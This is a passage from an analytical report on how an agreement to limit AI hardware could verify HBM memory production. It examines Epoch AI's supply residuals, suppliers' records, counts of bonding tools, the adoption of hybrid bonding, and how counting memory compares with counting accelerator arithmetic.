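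The residual is the estimated supply minus this use. The table's annual residuals and its dollar figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 are calculated from Epoch AI's totals and percentages.

| Period | Estimated supply | Residual | Residual as share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $18 billion | $6 billion | 34% |
| Q4 2024 | $7.5 billion | $2.65 billion | 36% |
| Q1 2025 | $6.5 billion | $0.94 billion | 15% |
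| Q4 2025 | $11.2 billion | $0.3 billion | 3% |
| 2025 | $35 billion | $3.5 billion | 10% |

For the fourth quarter of 2024, Epoch AI puts the residual at about 38% in its answers to common questions and 36% in its description of the method. It links the residual to Chinese stockpiling. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China in early December 2024, and they took effect at the end of the month. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone. If each held 16 GB and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte, they were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, or half to nearly two-thirds of the quarter's residual. After the controls took effect, the residual fell by more than half.

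The fall in early 2025 is good evidence that the residual contains something real. The high figure for late 2024 is weaker evidence of a December rush, because the residual was already high. Subtracting the fourth quarter from the annual total gives an average of about 33% for the first three quarters, so the share rose by only three to five points. Earlier stockpiling may explain this. AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had already stockpiled 6 million Samsung stacks before the rush, while the US government was signalling that controls were coming. At the same size and price, the stockpile and the rush purchases would together be worth $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion, or 40% to 50% of the residual for 2024. The rest could include memory for other chip designers, unsold stock or errors in the estimates.

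The December shipments would also have far exceeded China's usual share of Samsung's HBM exports, which the Asia Business Daily put at about 20%. For $1.4 billion of memory to be 20% of the total, Samsung's HBM exports would have had to be $7 billion, almost as much as the entire world market that quarter. So either Chinese buyers took much more than their usual share, as they would if they were stockpiling, or SemiAnalysis's estimate is too high.

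### How much the residual can bear

Epoch AI measured the uncertainty by running its model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. In about 5% of the runs for 2025, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced. That is possible only if they drew on earlier stocks, so most of these runs probably contain an error. Epoch AI concludes that the 2025 residual likely reflects a real gap. But if the errors are about as likely to be high as low, a 5% chance of a negative residual implies a 90% range from roughly nothing to $7 billion, or a fifth of the world's supply.

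The Samsung stacks in the December estimate cost about $200 each. At that price, a residual of $3.5 billion would equal more than 17 million stacks, enough for about 2 million accelerators with eight stacks each. Newer stacks cost more, so the true number would be lower, but even a quantity near that would be too large for negotiators of an agreement to limit AI hardware to ignore.

The residual is the difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers have a big effect on it. If Epoch AI's price per gigabyte for the memory in American accelerators were 10% too high, its estimate of their use would be about $3 billion too high, which is nearly the whole residual for 2025. TrendForce estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accounted for 95% of HBM by value in 2025, against Epoch AI's 90%. The two estimates agree well on each designer's purchases but differ by a factor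 of two on what is left for everyone else.

Quarterly residuals are less reliable than annual ones, mainly because of timing. If the accelerators sold in one quarter contain $6 billion of HBM, the two-thirds rule assigns $4 billion of it to the previous quarter. If the right proportion were half, $1 billion would be in the wrong quarter, an error equal to 13% of world supply in the fourth quarter of 2024. Over a full year, most such errors cancel out because they only shift HBM between neighbouring quarters. The annual supply figures are also more reliable, since Micron and Goldman Sachs estimated them directly, while the quarterly ones depend on Counterpoint's market shares.

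The fourth quarter of 2025 is especially uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that HBM makes up 30% to 70% of the raw materials Nvidia held for its accelerators, and that Nvidia acquired 70% of that HBM in the fourth quarter. With the added uncertainty about how much of the inventory was for accelerators, Epoch AI attributes $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion of HBM to the quarter. The width of that range is nearly three times the residual. Nvidia's inventory figures are also from late January, so they include some production from 2026.

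The market is growing so fast that even an annual figure depends on where the year begins. In an earlier version of the analysis, Epoch AI shifted the year about eight weeks earlier to match the supply of HBM with the accelerators that used it. This reduced the 2025 supply from $35 billion to $31.6 billion, a change about as large as the later residual. Epoch AI also estimates the total bandwidth of HBM shipped, but it calculates this from accelerator sales, so the estimate isn't an independent check on supply.

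In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still had data only through 2025. An annual limit would need more timely figures, taken from records that an inspector could open.

### What three suppliers make possible

With access to company records, nobody would need to estimate production from revenue. Each supplier could declare the stacks it made and who bought them, and an inspector could cover nearly all of the world's output by auditing three declarations. There are also few customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone bought 69% of HBM by value in 2025, so its purchase records would cover most of the market.

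The inspector could then check each supplier's production with a simple identity:

stacks produced = stacks shipped + increase in unsold stock

Shipped stacks appear in the records of the seller, the buyer and the packaging company. To hide a sale, a supplier would need help from at least one other company, and usually two. Unsold stock is easier to hide, because nobody else has a record of it. An inspector would have to visit the warehouses, or check for missing stacks using the counts of base dies and test results from the production line.

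Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle, though probably not a decisive one. A competitor could use a company's yields to work out its costs, and a customer could use them to demand a lower price. The companies could give their data to an inspectorate in confidence, but if it published even a combined total, SK Hynix could subtract its own output to learn what Samsung and Micron had made together. With a good guess about Micron's output, it could then estimate Samsung's. The inspectorate could publish totals late or in broad ranges, or share them only with the governments in the agreement.

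South Korea and the United States, which are allies, have authority over all three suppliers, although Micron's production in Taiwan would require access there too. This should make it easier for the United States to obtain the records, but it would also give China less reason to trust them unless its own inspectors could take part.

The same records would give the United States very little information about Chinese production. Analysts build the world total from the three suppliers' output, so subtracting that output from the total wouldn't help. China's output is also too small to detect in the wafer estimates. The ranges for SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron add up to 350,000 to 450,000 wafers a month, an uncertainty of 100,000. If those three make 97% of the world's production, the remaining 3% is 11,000 to 14,000 wafers.

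## What bonding tools reveal about stacking capacity

The three suppliers keep their wafer starts and yields secret, but they buy many of their bonders, the machines that stack the dies, from other companies. The number and speed of a factory's bonders limit how many stacks it can make, and an outsider can calculate that limit without yield figures.

### How a bonder stacks dies

A thermocompression (TC) bonder has a moving head that picks up a memory die, lines it up over the dies already in place and presses it down. A heater in the head melts the die's thousands of tiny solder bumps, which harden into joints as the head cools. The connections are about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonder has to place each die to within a few micrometres or less, according to SemiAnalysis. It also has to press evenly to avoid warping the stack. *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal* (Eitan,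 2026) describes a machine from ASMPT, a toolmaker based in Singapore, that can heat a die to 400°C and press with up to 300 newtons, about the weight of 30 kilograms.

Samsung and Micron use TC-NCF, in which NCF stands for non-conductive film. They coat the dies with the film before stacking them. As the bonder presses a die down, the film fills the gap around the bumps while the solder forms the joints, so the bonder finishes each layer before starting the next. The process keeps thin dies flat and the gaps even. Eitan lists its drawbacks as lower throughput, higher cost and poorer heat conduction.

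In SK Hynix's process, mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF), the bonder does less of the work. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the bonder dips each die in flux, which cleans the solder, and sets it down without pressure. An oven later melts all the joints at once. The thinner dies in twelve-layer stacks bend more easily, so SK Hynix added a short burst of high heat as each die lands. This fuses the die's bumps to the pads below, which keeps the die flat until the stack reaches the oven.

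SK Hynix uses thermocompression (TC) bonders only to tack the dies in place. It therefore still buys them, even though SemiAnalysis describes the company as having sidestepped thermocompression bonding. Hanmi Semiconductor, the South Korean company that dominates the TC bonder market, sells machines for both SK Hynix's process and thermocompression bonding, so an outsider who has counted a factory's bonders also needs to know which process they run.

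### From tools to stacks

The upper limit on a factory's output is:

stacks per month = tools × placements per hour × hours per month × utilisation ÷ layers

Utilisation is the share of hours a tool is working. "Layers" again means memory dies only, because the base dies are already in the wafer underneath. The result is the number of stacks the factory can attempt, some of which will fail.

Published placement rates are scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3*, from 2022, puts an advanced TC bonder at roughly 500 to 1,000 dies an hour. At 80% utilisation, a tool runs for 576 hours in a 720-hour month and places 288,000 to 576,000 dies, enough for 24,000 to 48,000 twelve-layer stacks.

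The rate for MR-MUF is much less certain. SK Hynix has claimed a roughly three-fold gain in productivity and, in a statement that TechPowerUp reproduced, a four-fold gain over its previous technology. Multiplying the TC-NCF rate by three or four gives 1,500 to 4,000 dies an hour. But the claims seem to cover the whole process, including filling the gaps, so the bonder itself may not be that much faster. Ordinary flip-chip machines, which also set dies down for an oven to join, place 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. SK Hynix's bonders are presumably slower, since they heat each die.

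| Process | Placements per hour | Twelve-layer stacks per tool per month |
|---|---|---|
| TC-NCF | 500–1,000 | 24,000–48,000 |
| MR-MUF, scaled from SK Hynix's claims | 1,500–4,000 | 72,000–192,000 |
| Ordinary flip-chip placement | 3,000–10,000 | 144,000–480,000 |

On these figures, one bonder at SK Hynix could do the work of anywhere from one and a half to eight bonders at Micron.

Micron's bonder purchases offer a rough test of the TC-NCF rate. In April 2025, Micron had reportedly ordered about 50 bonders from Hanmi and was considering 20 to 30 more (Wang, 2025, *The TC Bonder Drama*). It had received "dozens" the year before. If that means about 30, Micron would have at least 100 tools, able to stack 2.4 million to 4.8 million twelve-layer units a month. The industry estimates in the previous section imply that Micron processes about 50,000 HBM wafers a month. At the example factory's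 yields, those wafers would supply dies for 1.7 million stacks. The tools could therefore handle about 1.4 to 2.9 times as many dies as the wafers provide. Micron may have bought tools ahead of an expansion, or the tools may work more slowly than the published rates suggest. Either way, the tool count gives a valid but loose upper limit.

As with wafer estimates, the bonding limit is easier to use in gigabytes than in stacks, because a bonder places the same number of dies whether the stacks have eight layers or twelve.

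### Who sells the bonders

Hanmi had 71.2% of the revenue from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, followed by SEMES with 13.1%, and ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics with 5.6% each. All other vendors together had 4.5%. The research firm TechInsights compiled these figures and Hanmi announced them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (2025).

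More recent reports give similar shares but don't seem to be based on new data. In April 2026, 김, a reporter for the Korean news agency Newspim, put Hanmi's share at over 70%. A Taiwanese article from July, 莊's *HBM封裝技術轉向！三星、SK海力士同步決定*, still used 71.2%.

The market looks about as concentrated as HBM production itself, but relying on the vendors' records has two problems. First, SEMES is a subsidiary of Samsung, so its records would not be independent evidence of how many tools Samsung has. Second, a vendor's share of one year's sales can differ greatly from its share of the tools in a particular factory. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT* (2025) cites Korean press reports that SK Hynix was using about 50 bonders for HBM4 in December 2025, roughly half of them from ASMPT. But ASMPT's 5.6% share of the market in the nine months that TechInsights measured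 comes to only about $19 million, or some seven machines at the 4 billion won it reportedly charges for each, so it probably delivered most of its SK Hynix machines outside that period. An inspector would need records of every vendor's deliveries over many years, and would have to subtract the machines since scrapped.

### Counting tools from filings and sales

An order from SK Hynix in June 2026 shows how a tool count can start from a public filing. Hanmi disclosed a 44.2 billion won ($28.7 million) contract to supply TC bonders by early September. The Korea Herald reported that a TC bonder typically costs around 3 billion won, and industry watchers inferred from that price that the order was for 15 machines. They expected the machines to go to SK Hynix's new M15X factory in Cheongju. Company accounts don't provide this much detail about any single HBM plant.

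The weak point in this estimate is the price of a TC bonder. Hanmi's chairman has said that bonders for the newer hybrid process cost over 10 billion won, more than twice as much as his TC bonders, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Reportedly Eyes Hybrid Bonders by 2027* (2025), so a TC bonder could cost nearly 5 billion won. According to reports in TrendForce's *Hybrid Bonder Market Could Hit $2B by 2028* (2025), hybrid bonders also cost more than twice as much as TC bonders, but their price is only 4 billion won, which implies less than 2 billion for a TC bonder. The June order would cover 9 machines at 5 billion won each, or 22 at 2 billion. Even at the TC-NCF rate, their maximum output could be anywhere from about 0.2 million to 1.1 million twelve-layer stacks a month.

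Many orders never appear in a filing. A company on South Korea's main stock exchange has to disclose a contract only if it is worth at least 5% of the previous year's sales (이, 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*). Hanmi's threshold for 2026 is 28.8 billion won, so an order for nine tools at 3 billion won each could go undisclosed. Nine TC-NCF tools could assemble 216,000 to 432,000 stacks a month, enough for 27,000 to 54,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Hanmi's chairman expects sales to increase by at least 40% in 2026 (ZDNet Korea, 2026), which would raise the 2027 threshold to about 40 billion won and let an order for 13 tools go undisclosed.

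In December 2025, TrendForce relayed a report that SK Hynix would probably order about 100 bonders in March 2026. The June filing covered only about 15. SK Hynix may have ordered the rest from other vendors or in contracts too small to disclose, or it may have changed its plans.

Annual sales figures avoid the problem of small contracts. Hanmi's revenue from HBM bonders was about 366 billion won in the first nine months of 2025, which implies about 120 tools at the mid-2026 price of 3 billion won each. This estimate assumes that the price was the same in 2025, that all the revenue came from new machines rather than parts or servicing, and that Hanmi recorded each sale when it delivered the machine. The first assumption is doubtful because Hanmi reportedly raised its prices for SK Hynix by 25% to 28% in spring 2025. If the average price was 2.4 billion won, the revenue implies about 150 tools.

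Tools from earlier years add to the total. In May 2024, an analyst quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rises on Expectations of Increased Demand for HBM TC Bonder* put Hanmi's bonder sales at about 10 billion won in 2023 and forecast over 300 billion for 2024. If the forecast was right, Hanmi sold roughly 225 machines between the start of 2023 and September 2025. At the TC-NCF rate, those machines could assemble 5.4 million to 10.8 million stacks a month. The 350,000 to 450,000 wafers a month estimated for the three suppliers a year later would supply dies for 12 million to 15 million stacks. SK Hynix's faster process, other vendors' machines and Hanmi's later sales could easily make up the difference. The two methods are therefore compatible, but neither is precise enough to detect a supplier hiding a tenth of its production.

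### Why a tool count is only an upper limit

Factories don't use all the bonders they own. In December 2025, SK Hynix reportedly wasn't using any of the machines it had bought from Hanwha Semitech, another Korean toolmaker. Reports also conflict on which machines work well enough to use. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2025 that a batch of ASMPT bonders didn't work for SK Hynix's twelve-layer HBM3E. Four months later, TrendForce relayed a report in which SK Hynix credited ASMPT's machines with helping it mass-produce that product.

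Bonding tools can have far more capacity than is used, as SK Hynix's 50 HBM4 bonders show. At the speeds implied by the company's productivity claims, they could assemble 3.6 million to 9.6 million twelve-layer stacks a month. The wafer estimates for September 2026 imply that SK Hynix's capacity for all generations of HBM was 4.4 million to 5.9 million stacks. In December 2025, HBM4 was only starting to replace HBM3E, so the bonders must have been idle much of the time or much slower than the claims suggest.

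A shortage of bonders would bring actual output closer to the limit, since factories would have more reason to keep every machine busy. Hanmi has warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output*). But Hanmi makes these tools, so it has an interest in persuading customers to order early.

Upgrades can cause the opposite error by raising output above what an inspector thought possible. Eitan writes that new heaters will let ASMPT's bonders heat and cool faster. Hanmi advertised its 2025 model as much more productive than competing machines, according to Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025). The seven ASMPT machines that SK Hynix ordered in late 2025 have two bonding heads each, so counting each machine as one ordinary tool could understate their capacity by half. An inspector would have to record the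 model and the number of heads, and time the machine on the actual product.

Packaging companies use similar bonders to join finished HBM stacks to processors, so not every bonder makes HBM. Hanmi showed five bonders for this work in September 2026 and already supplies four of them for mass production, according to *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화* (조, 2026). An unnamed Taiwanese chip manufacturer reportedly ordered at least ten packaging bonders from Hanmi, in a contract just too small to require disclosure. Dividing Hanmi's total revenue by the price of a bonder would count these machines as HBM tools.

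ASMPT's position shows how large this other market is. The company has claimed the world's largest installed base of TC bonders and associates them with high-performance computing, yet it earned only 5.6% of HBM bonder revenue in 2025. Eitan describes its current series as suitable for both processors and stacked memory, so some machines in a processor packaging plant might be able to stack memory with different settings and parts. Whether an inspector should count them depends on how quickly a company could convert them, which no published test seems to have measured.

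### The dispute between Hanmi and SK Hynix

A bonder needs regular maintenance, and its vendor has much of the expertise. A commercial dispute in spring 2025 showed how much power this can give a vendor.

Hanmi was SK Hynix's only supplier of HBM bonders from 2017 until late 2024, when SK Hynix began buying from ASMPT. In March 2025, SK Hynix also signed a contract with Hanwha Semitech. Hanmi, which was already suing Hanwha over patents, reacted angrily. It raised its prices, started charging for maintenance that had been free, and withdrew its engineers, about 60 according to TrendForce, from SK Hynix's HBM line in Icheon. Wang relays another possible motive, that Hanmi wanted to concentrate on more profitable orders from Micron.

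SemiAnalysis judged that without this support, SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, if not weeks. Hanwha had not yet delivered its machines, and Micron and Samsung could not have replaced the lost output quickly. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned. Production never stopped, so the estimate was never tested. A company with more time to prepare could train its own technicians and stockpile spare parts. Even so, SK Hynix's decision to settle the dispute suggests that it took the threat seriously.

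Vendors could help an inspectorate estimate output and enforce an agreement. Their field engineers learn which machines are running, how hard the factory uses them and when it moves or modifies them. Their service records could help inspectors estimate the number of stacks from the number of tools, especially if the machines log each placement. A vendor could also withdraw support from a factory that broke an agreement, which would reduce the factory's output even if it kept the machines.

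SK Hynix has since reduced its dependence on Hanmi. Having more vendors makes both kinds of help harder to organise, because an inspectorate would need each vendor's cooperation and the vendors don't get along. Hanmi and Hanwha were still fighting over bonder patents in a Seoul court in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*).

### Hybrid bonding

Solder bumps take up height, and a stack can't be much taller than the processor beside it. Hybrid bonding eliminates the bumps. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) describes the process. The manufacturer polishes two surfaces of copper and insulator until their height varies by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, then brings them together. The insulating surfaces stick on contact. Heating the assembly to 200–300°C makes the copper pads expand until they meet and join. A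 single particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart and ruin many connections.

In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a machine aligns two complete wafers and joins all their dies at once. This is fast, but the dies must be the same size, and the machine bonds defective dies along with good ones. If 80% of dies work, a stack of twelve has about a 7% chance of having no defective dies. Die-to-wafer bonding suits HBM better because the manufacturer can test the dies first and stack only the good ones. This method is slower because the machine places dies one at a time.

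Besi, a Dutch toolmaker, has about 70% of the market for hybrid bonders, according to 莊. It sells an integrated system with Applied Materials that places about 1,600 dies an hour, and its own bonders are rated at nearly 2,000. At these speeds, and with the same working hours as before, one tool could handle 77,000 to 96,000 twelve-layer stacks a month, well above the estimate for TC-NCF. However, these are general machine ratings, and no memory maker has shown that it can sustain them on tall HBM stacks.

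ASMPT also sells a die-to-wafer machine. In South Korea, Hanwha Semitech developed a new hybrid bonder in February 2026 (조, 2026, *한화세미텍, 차세대 패키징 승부…FOPLP 장비 첫 공개*). SEMES is developing one for Samsung, and LG Electronics reportedly plans to mass-produce its own by 2028. Hanmi launched its first model in 2020 and planned to show a prototype of its second by the end of 2026.

### When memory makers will adopt it

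Predictions of when HBM would adopt hybrid bonding have repeatedly been too early. Samsung publicly committed in May 2025 to using it for HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Besi expected demand to surge in the second half of 2025, partly because of HBM4 products due in 2026 and 2027. Its orders in that half were more than 60% higher than in the first, helped by early HBM4 production lines. In October 2025, Korean analysts predicted that half of all HBM would use hybrid bonding by 2028.

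By July 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix had both decided against hybrid bonding for HBM4, according to industry sources cited by 莊. An inspector who took Besi's orders as a sign of imminent production would have expected hybrid-bonded stacks that nobody made.

Hanmi expects volume use of hybrid bonding in 2029 or 2030. A later date benefits the company because it prolongs the market for its TC bonders. Hanmi's own hybrid bonder is also behind schedule. The Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge* (2024) reported that Hanmi planned to release it in the second half of 2026, but a year later the company was aiming for the end of 2027.

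Others have nevertheless reached similar conclusions. In August 2026, Jaesik Lee, an SK Hynix vice president, said the company didn't expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, so HBM5 would be the earliest generation to use it. Counterpoint Research's *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory* (2026) forecasts that SK Hynix will introduce HBM5 in 2029 or 2030 and that mass adoption of hybrid bonding will come then. SK Hynix also has a stake in the question, since MR-MUF is one of its strengths, but it has reportedly ordered a production system from Applied Materials and Besi for about 20 billion won.

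Samsung might adopt hybrid bonding sooner, in some sixteen-layer HBM4E at the earliest, according to expectations reported in March 2026 by ZDNet Korea's *차세대 HBM '두께 완화' 본격화…삼성·SK 본딩 기술 향방은*. But Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and process control could delay adoption again, beyond HBM5.

The choice of bonding method depends partly on how tall a stack may be. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, raised the limit from 720 to 775 micrometres for HBM4, which made room for sixteen layers with solder bumps. Eitan reports that ASMPT and a major HBM supplier have made a sixteen-layer sample within that height using TC bonding. JEDEC's members are now discussing a limit of 825 to 900 micrometres or more for stacks of twenty layers. ZDNet Korea reported that a limit of 900 could delay hybrid bonding by about five years.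 According to 莊, JEDEC has already raised the limit to 1,000, but that is probably wrong, because a month later Lee still gave it as 775.

The argument for keeping the 775-micrometre height limit is that standard processor wafers are equally thick, so a taller stack would stick up beside the processor and get in the way of the cooling plate. TSMC plans to stack processor dies, which would make processors thicker and weaken that argument. Memory makers also favour a higher limit because it would let them keep using their existing machines. Hybrid bonding is therefore unlikely to account for much of the three suppliers' output before 2029, but an agreement meant to last into the 2030s should include a way to count it.

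### Counting a mixed fleet

Memory makers couldn't replace all their TC bonders at once, so TC bonders and their replacements would probably operate side by side for years. An inspector would then have to calculate the limit for each type separately and add the results.

Suppose a factory has 100 TC-NCF bonders and 20 hybrid bonders, and makes sixteen-layer stacks. In a month of 576 working hours, the TC bonders could assemble 1.8 million to 3.6 million stacks and the hybrid bonders 1.2 million to 1.4 million, for a total of 3.0 million to 5.0 million. An inspector who mistook all 120 machines for TC bonders would estimate 2.2 million to 4.3 million, which is 14% to 27% too low. The factory could then exceed the inspector's upper limit with the machines it already has.

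Sales figures also become harder to interpret. Revenue of 100 billion won could represent 33 TC bonders at 3 billion won each, 25 hybrid bonders at 4 billion, fewer than 10 at the price Hanmi's chairman gave, or only five systems like the one SK Hynix reportedly ordered. Most hybrid bonders so far also work on processors, so an inspector would have to find out where each one went before counting it towards HBM.

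If a producer used both methods in the same stack, adding the two limits would be wrong, because each stack would need time on both kinds of machine and the scarcer kind would set the limit. A producer might also bond whole wafers in pairs, cut them into double dies and stack those with ordinary bonders. A twelve-layer stack would then need six placements instead of twelve, so the same bonders could make twice as many stacks. At a die yield of 80%, 36% of the pairs would contain at least one bad die, but a producer with plenty of wafers and few bonders might accept that loss. An inspector who counted only the machines that place single dies would then miss half of what the factory could make.

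## Counting memory compared with counting accelerator arithmetic

Wafers, company records and bonders can all produce a figure for memory, but an agreement would limit memory only as a stand-in for what accelerators can do. Accelerator arithmetic measures that more directly, by adding up computing speed:

accelerator arithmetic = (units of model A × rated speed of A) + (units of model B × rated speed of B) + …

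The formula is simple, but it needs a reliable number of units for every model and an agreed way to rate each one.

### Units and rated speed

Chip companies rarely publish how many units of each model they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales by dividing the company's AI computing revenue among its chip models, then dividing each amount by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million accelerators of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% above his figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

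Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database that contains these estimates, also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two, and Epoch AI is least confident in its Amazon figures.

The rated speed comes from a calculation, which Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, sets out for the H100. The chip has 528 units for matrix arithmetic. Each can multiply and add 512 pairs of 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, this gives:

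528 × 512 × 2 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

Lockwood calls such calculations "a bit contrived", because heat affects how fast a processor can run. The result also depends on three rules that the parties to an agreement would have to settle.

- **Number format.** FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers allow more operations per second but cause larger rounding errors.
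- **Sparsity.** Nvidia doubles a chip's rating when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the processor can skip. As Lockwood points out, the chip doesn't do any more arithmetic.
- **Partly disabled chips.** Manufacturers sell some processors with circuits switched off, because the circuits are faulty or because the company wants a slower product. Nvidia designed the H20, a slower Hopper chip, to meet American export limits. The H200 is almost six times as powerful, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank. An agreement would have to say whether a slowed chip counts at its rated speed or at the speed it could reach if someone reversed the change.

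Epoch AI measures each chip model's speed in 8-bit operations per second, without the sparsity bonus, and divides it by the H100's. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which the Compute Law Blog gives as:

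TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-adds per second × bits per number

TPP multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which offsets the extra speed that shorter numbers allow. The H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832, according to Introl's blog post *BIS Reverses Course*. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP stays the same. Most accelerators speed up in this proportion, so Epoch AI considers the choice of number format unimportant in most comparisons.

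### Where the rules change the result

Nvidia's B300 is an exception, because it runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Huawei's Ascend 910C, which the Institute for Progress called China's best chip in December 2025, has no 4-bit arithmetic. If one B300 matched three 910Cs at 8 bits, it would match nine at 4 bits. TPP reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because three times the speed on numbers half as long still gives the B300 a 50% higher TPP at 4 bits than at 8.

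The choice of numerical precision also affects comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress projected the computing power that the United States and China would get from accelerators made in 2026, assuming no American exports to China and no smuggling. The projected American lead was 21-fold at 8 bits and 49-fold at 4 bits. Under a treaty with a fixed allowance for each country, the United States would prefer to count at 8 bits, which makes its total smaller, and China would prefer 4 bits. The Institute mostly used 8 bits because it knew of no leading company that trained large models with 4-bit arithmetic, but it expected 4-bit use to grow. The most sensible counting rule could therefore change while an agreement was in force.

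Adjusting for sparsity on one chip but not another can reverse their ranking. Introl lists AMD's MI325X at 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes it 31% faster than the H200. If someone doubled Nvidia's figure to account for sparsity and left AMD's alone, the H200 would appear to be 52% faster.

Counting memory in gigabytes requires no such rules, because a chip's capacity is the same in every number format. The MI325X has 256 GB and the H200 has 141 GB, a ratio of 1.8. A chip's listed capacity can be slightly below what its stacks hold. The H200's six stacks average 23.5 GB, which suggests that they are 24 GB stacks with some capacity held back. The usefulness of a gigabyte does depend on the format, since a model's parameters take half as much space in 4 bits as in 8.

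Measures of arithmetic have also become outdated before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the US government replaced the formula it had used to control computer exports. Computer design had changed, and the old formula rated ordinary machines built from cheap processors the same as specialised supercomputers. Part of the problem was that it counted operations on short numbers, which AI has since made important again.

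Rating every product also takes a lot of work. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an analysis of more than 900 chips to find out which ones US controls covered. The analysts had to check each chip's total performance, performance density and purpose. They included general-purpose processors because the thresholds can cover those too. An HBM inspector would have far fewer products to classify, since three suppliers make a few generations at a time.

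### Few producers or few uses

TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced processor dies, so the small number of HBM suppliers is no reason to prefer counting memory. Epoch AI gives a range of 85% to 95% for TSMC's share of the processes that leading accelerators use. The two largest HBM suppliers together had 83% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so an inspector would have to audit all three suppliers to cover a larger share of HBM than TSMC has of advanced processor dies.

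A better reason to count memory is that HBM has few uses besides AI chips. Epoch AI found that the four big American AI chip designers took over 90% of HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Most advanced logic goes into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than the four designers combined.

This difference would matter if a producer tried to cheat. Suppose AI uses 12% of advanced logic wafers and a foundry secretly moves 1% of the remaining wafers to accelerators. AI's wafer supply would grow by about 7%. If AI uses 90% of HBM, moving 1% of the remaining HBM to AI would increase its supply by only about 0.1%. Logic inspectors would therefore have to monitor much more unrelated production to catch a fairly small diversion.

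But this comparison unfairly favors memory because it sets finished memory stacks against unfinished logic wafers, and DRAM wafers have many uses too. Finished accelerators are just as specific to AI as finished memory stacks, so memory has no advantage over them in this respect.

Advanced packaging has few producers and few uses. The four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI. An inspector on those packaging lines could count finished accelerators and record how much memory each one contains.

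These shares also change over time. AI's share of advanced logic is likely to rise, because Epoch AI expects accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin to move to the 3-nanometre process. Counting memory will then have less of an advantage over counting logic wafers.

### Epoch AI's estimate of memory shipped

The broadest public estimate of HBM in accelerators measures bandwidth. Epoch AI puts the combined memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million TB/s and finds that it has been growing 4.1-fold per year. The method is a multiplication:

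total bandwidth = number of each chip shipped × bandwidth of that chip, added over all chips and quarters

The estimate covers Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. The hardest part was Nvidia's Hopper generation, because the company never reported the H100 and H200 separately. Epoch AI assumed that the H200's share of Hopper shipments followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off:

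H200 share = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is time, t₀ is the midpoint of the changeover, k determines how fast it happened, and L is the share at which the H200 levelled off. Epoch AI drew random values for t₀, k and L and gave more weight to combinations that fitted six pieces of public evidence. Four of these are rough estimates of the H200's share of shipments: 5% in the second quarter of 2024, 25% in the third, 55% in the fourth and 85% in the first quarter of 2025. The other two are Nvidia's disclosed figure of 4 million Hoppers and an estimate that H200 production was about 2 million.

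The estimate of 2 million H200s is shaky. Epoch AI inferred it from a US rule that limits H200 exports to China to half the number of American sales, and from a Bloomberg report that these exports could reach 1 million. As support, it cited a Reuters report of about 700,000 unsold H200s, which would leave 1.3 million shipped. But only chips shipped to customers in the United States count under the rule. If Nvidia had shipped just 1.3 million, the export limit would have been 650,000 at most, which is less than the 1 million in Bloomberg's report.

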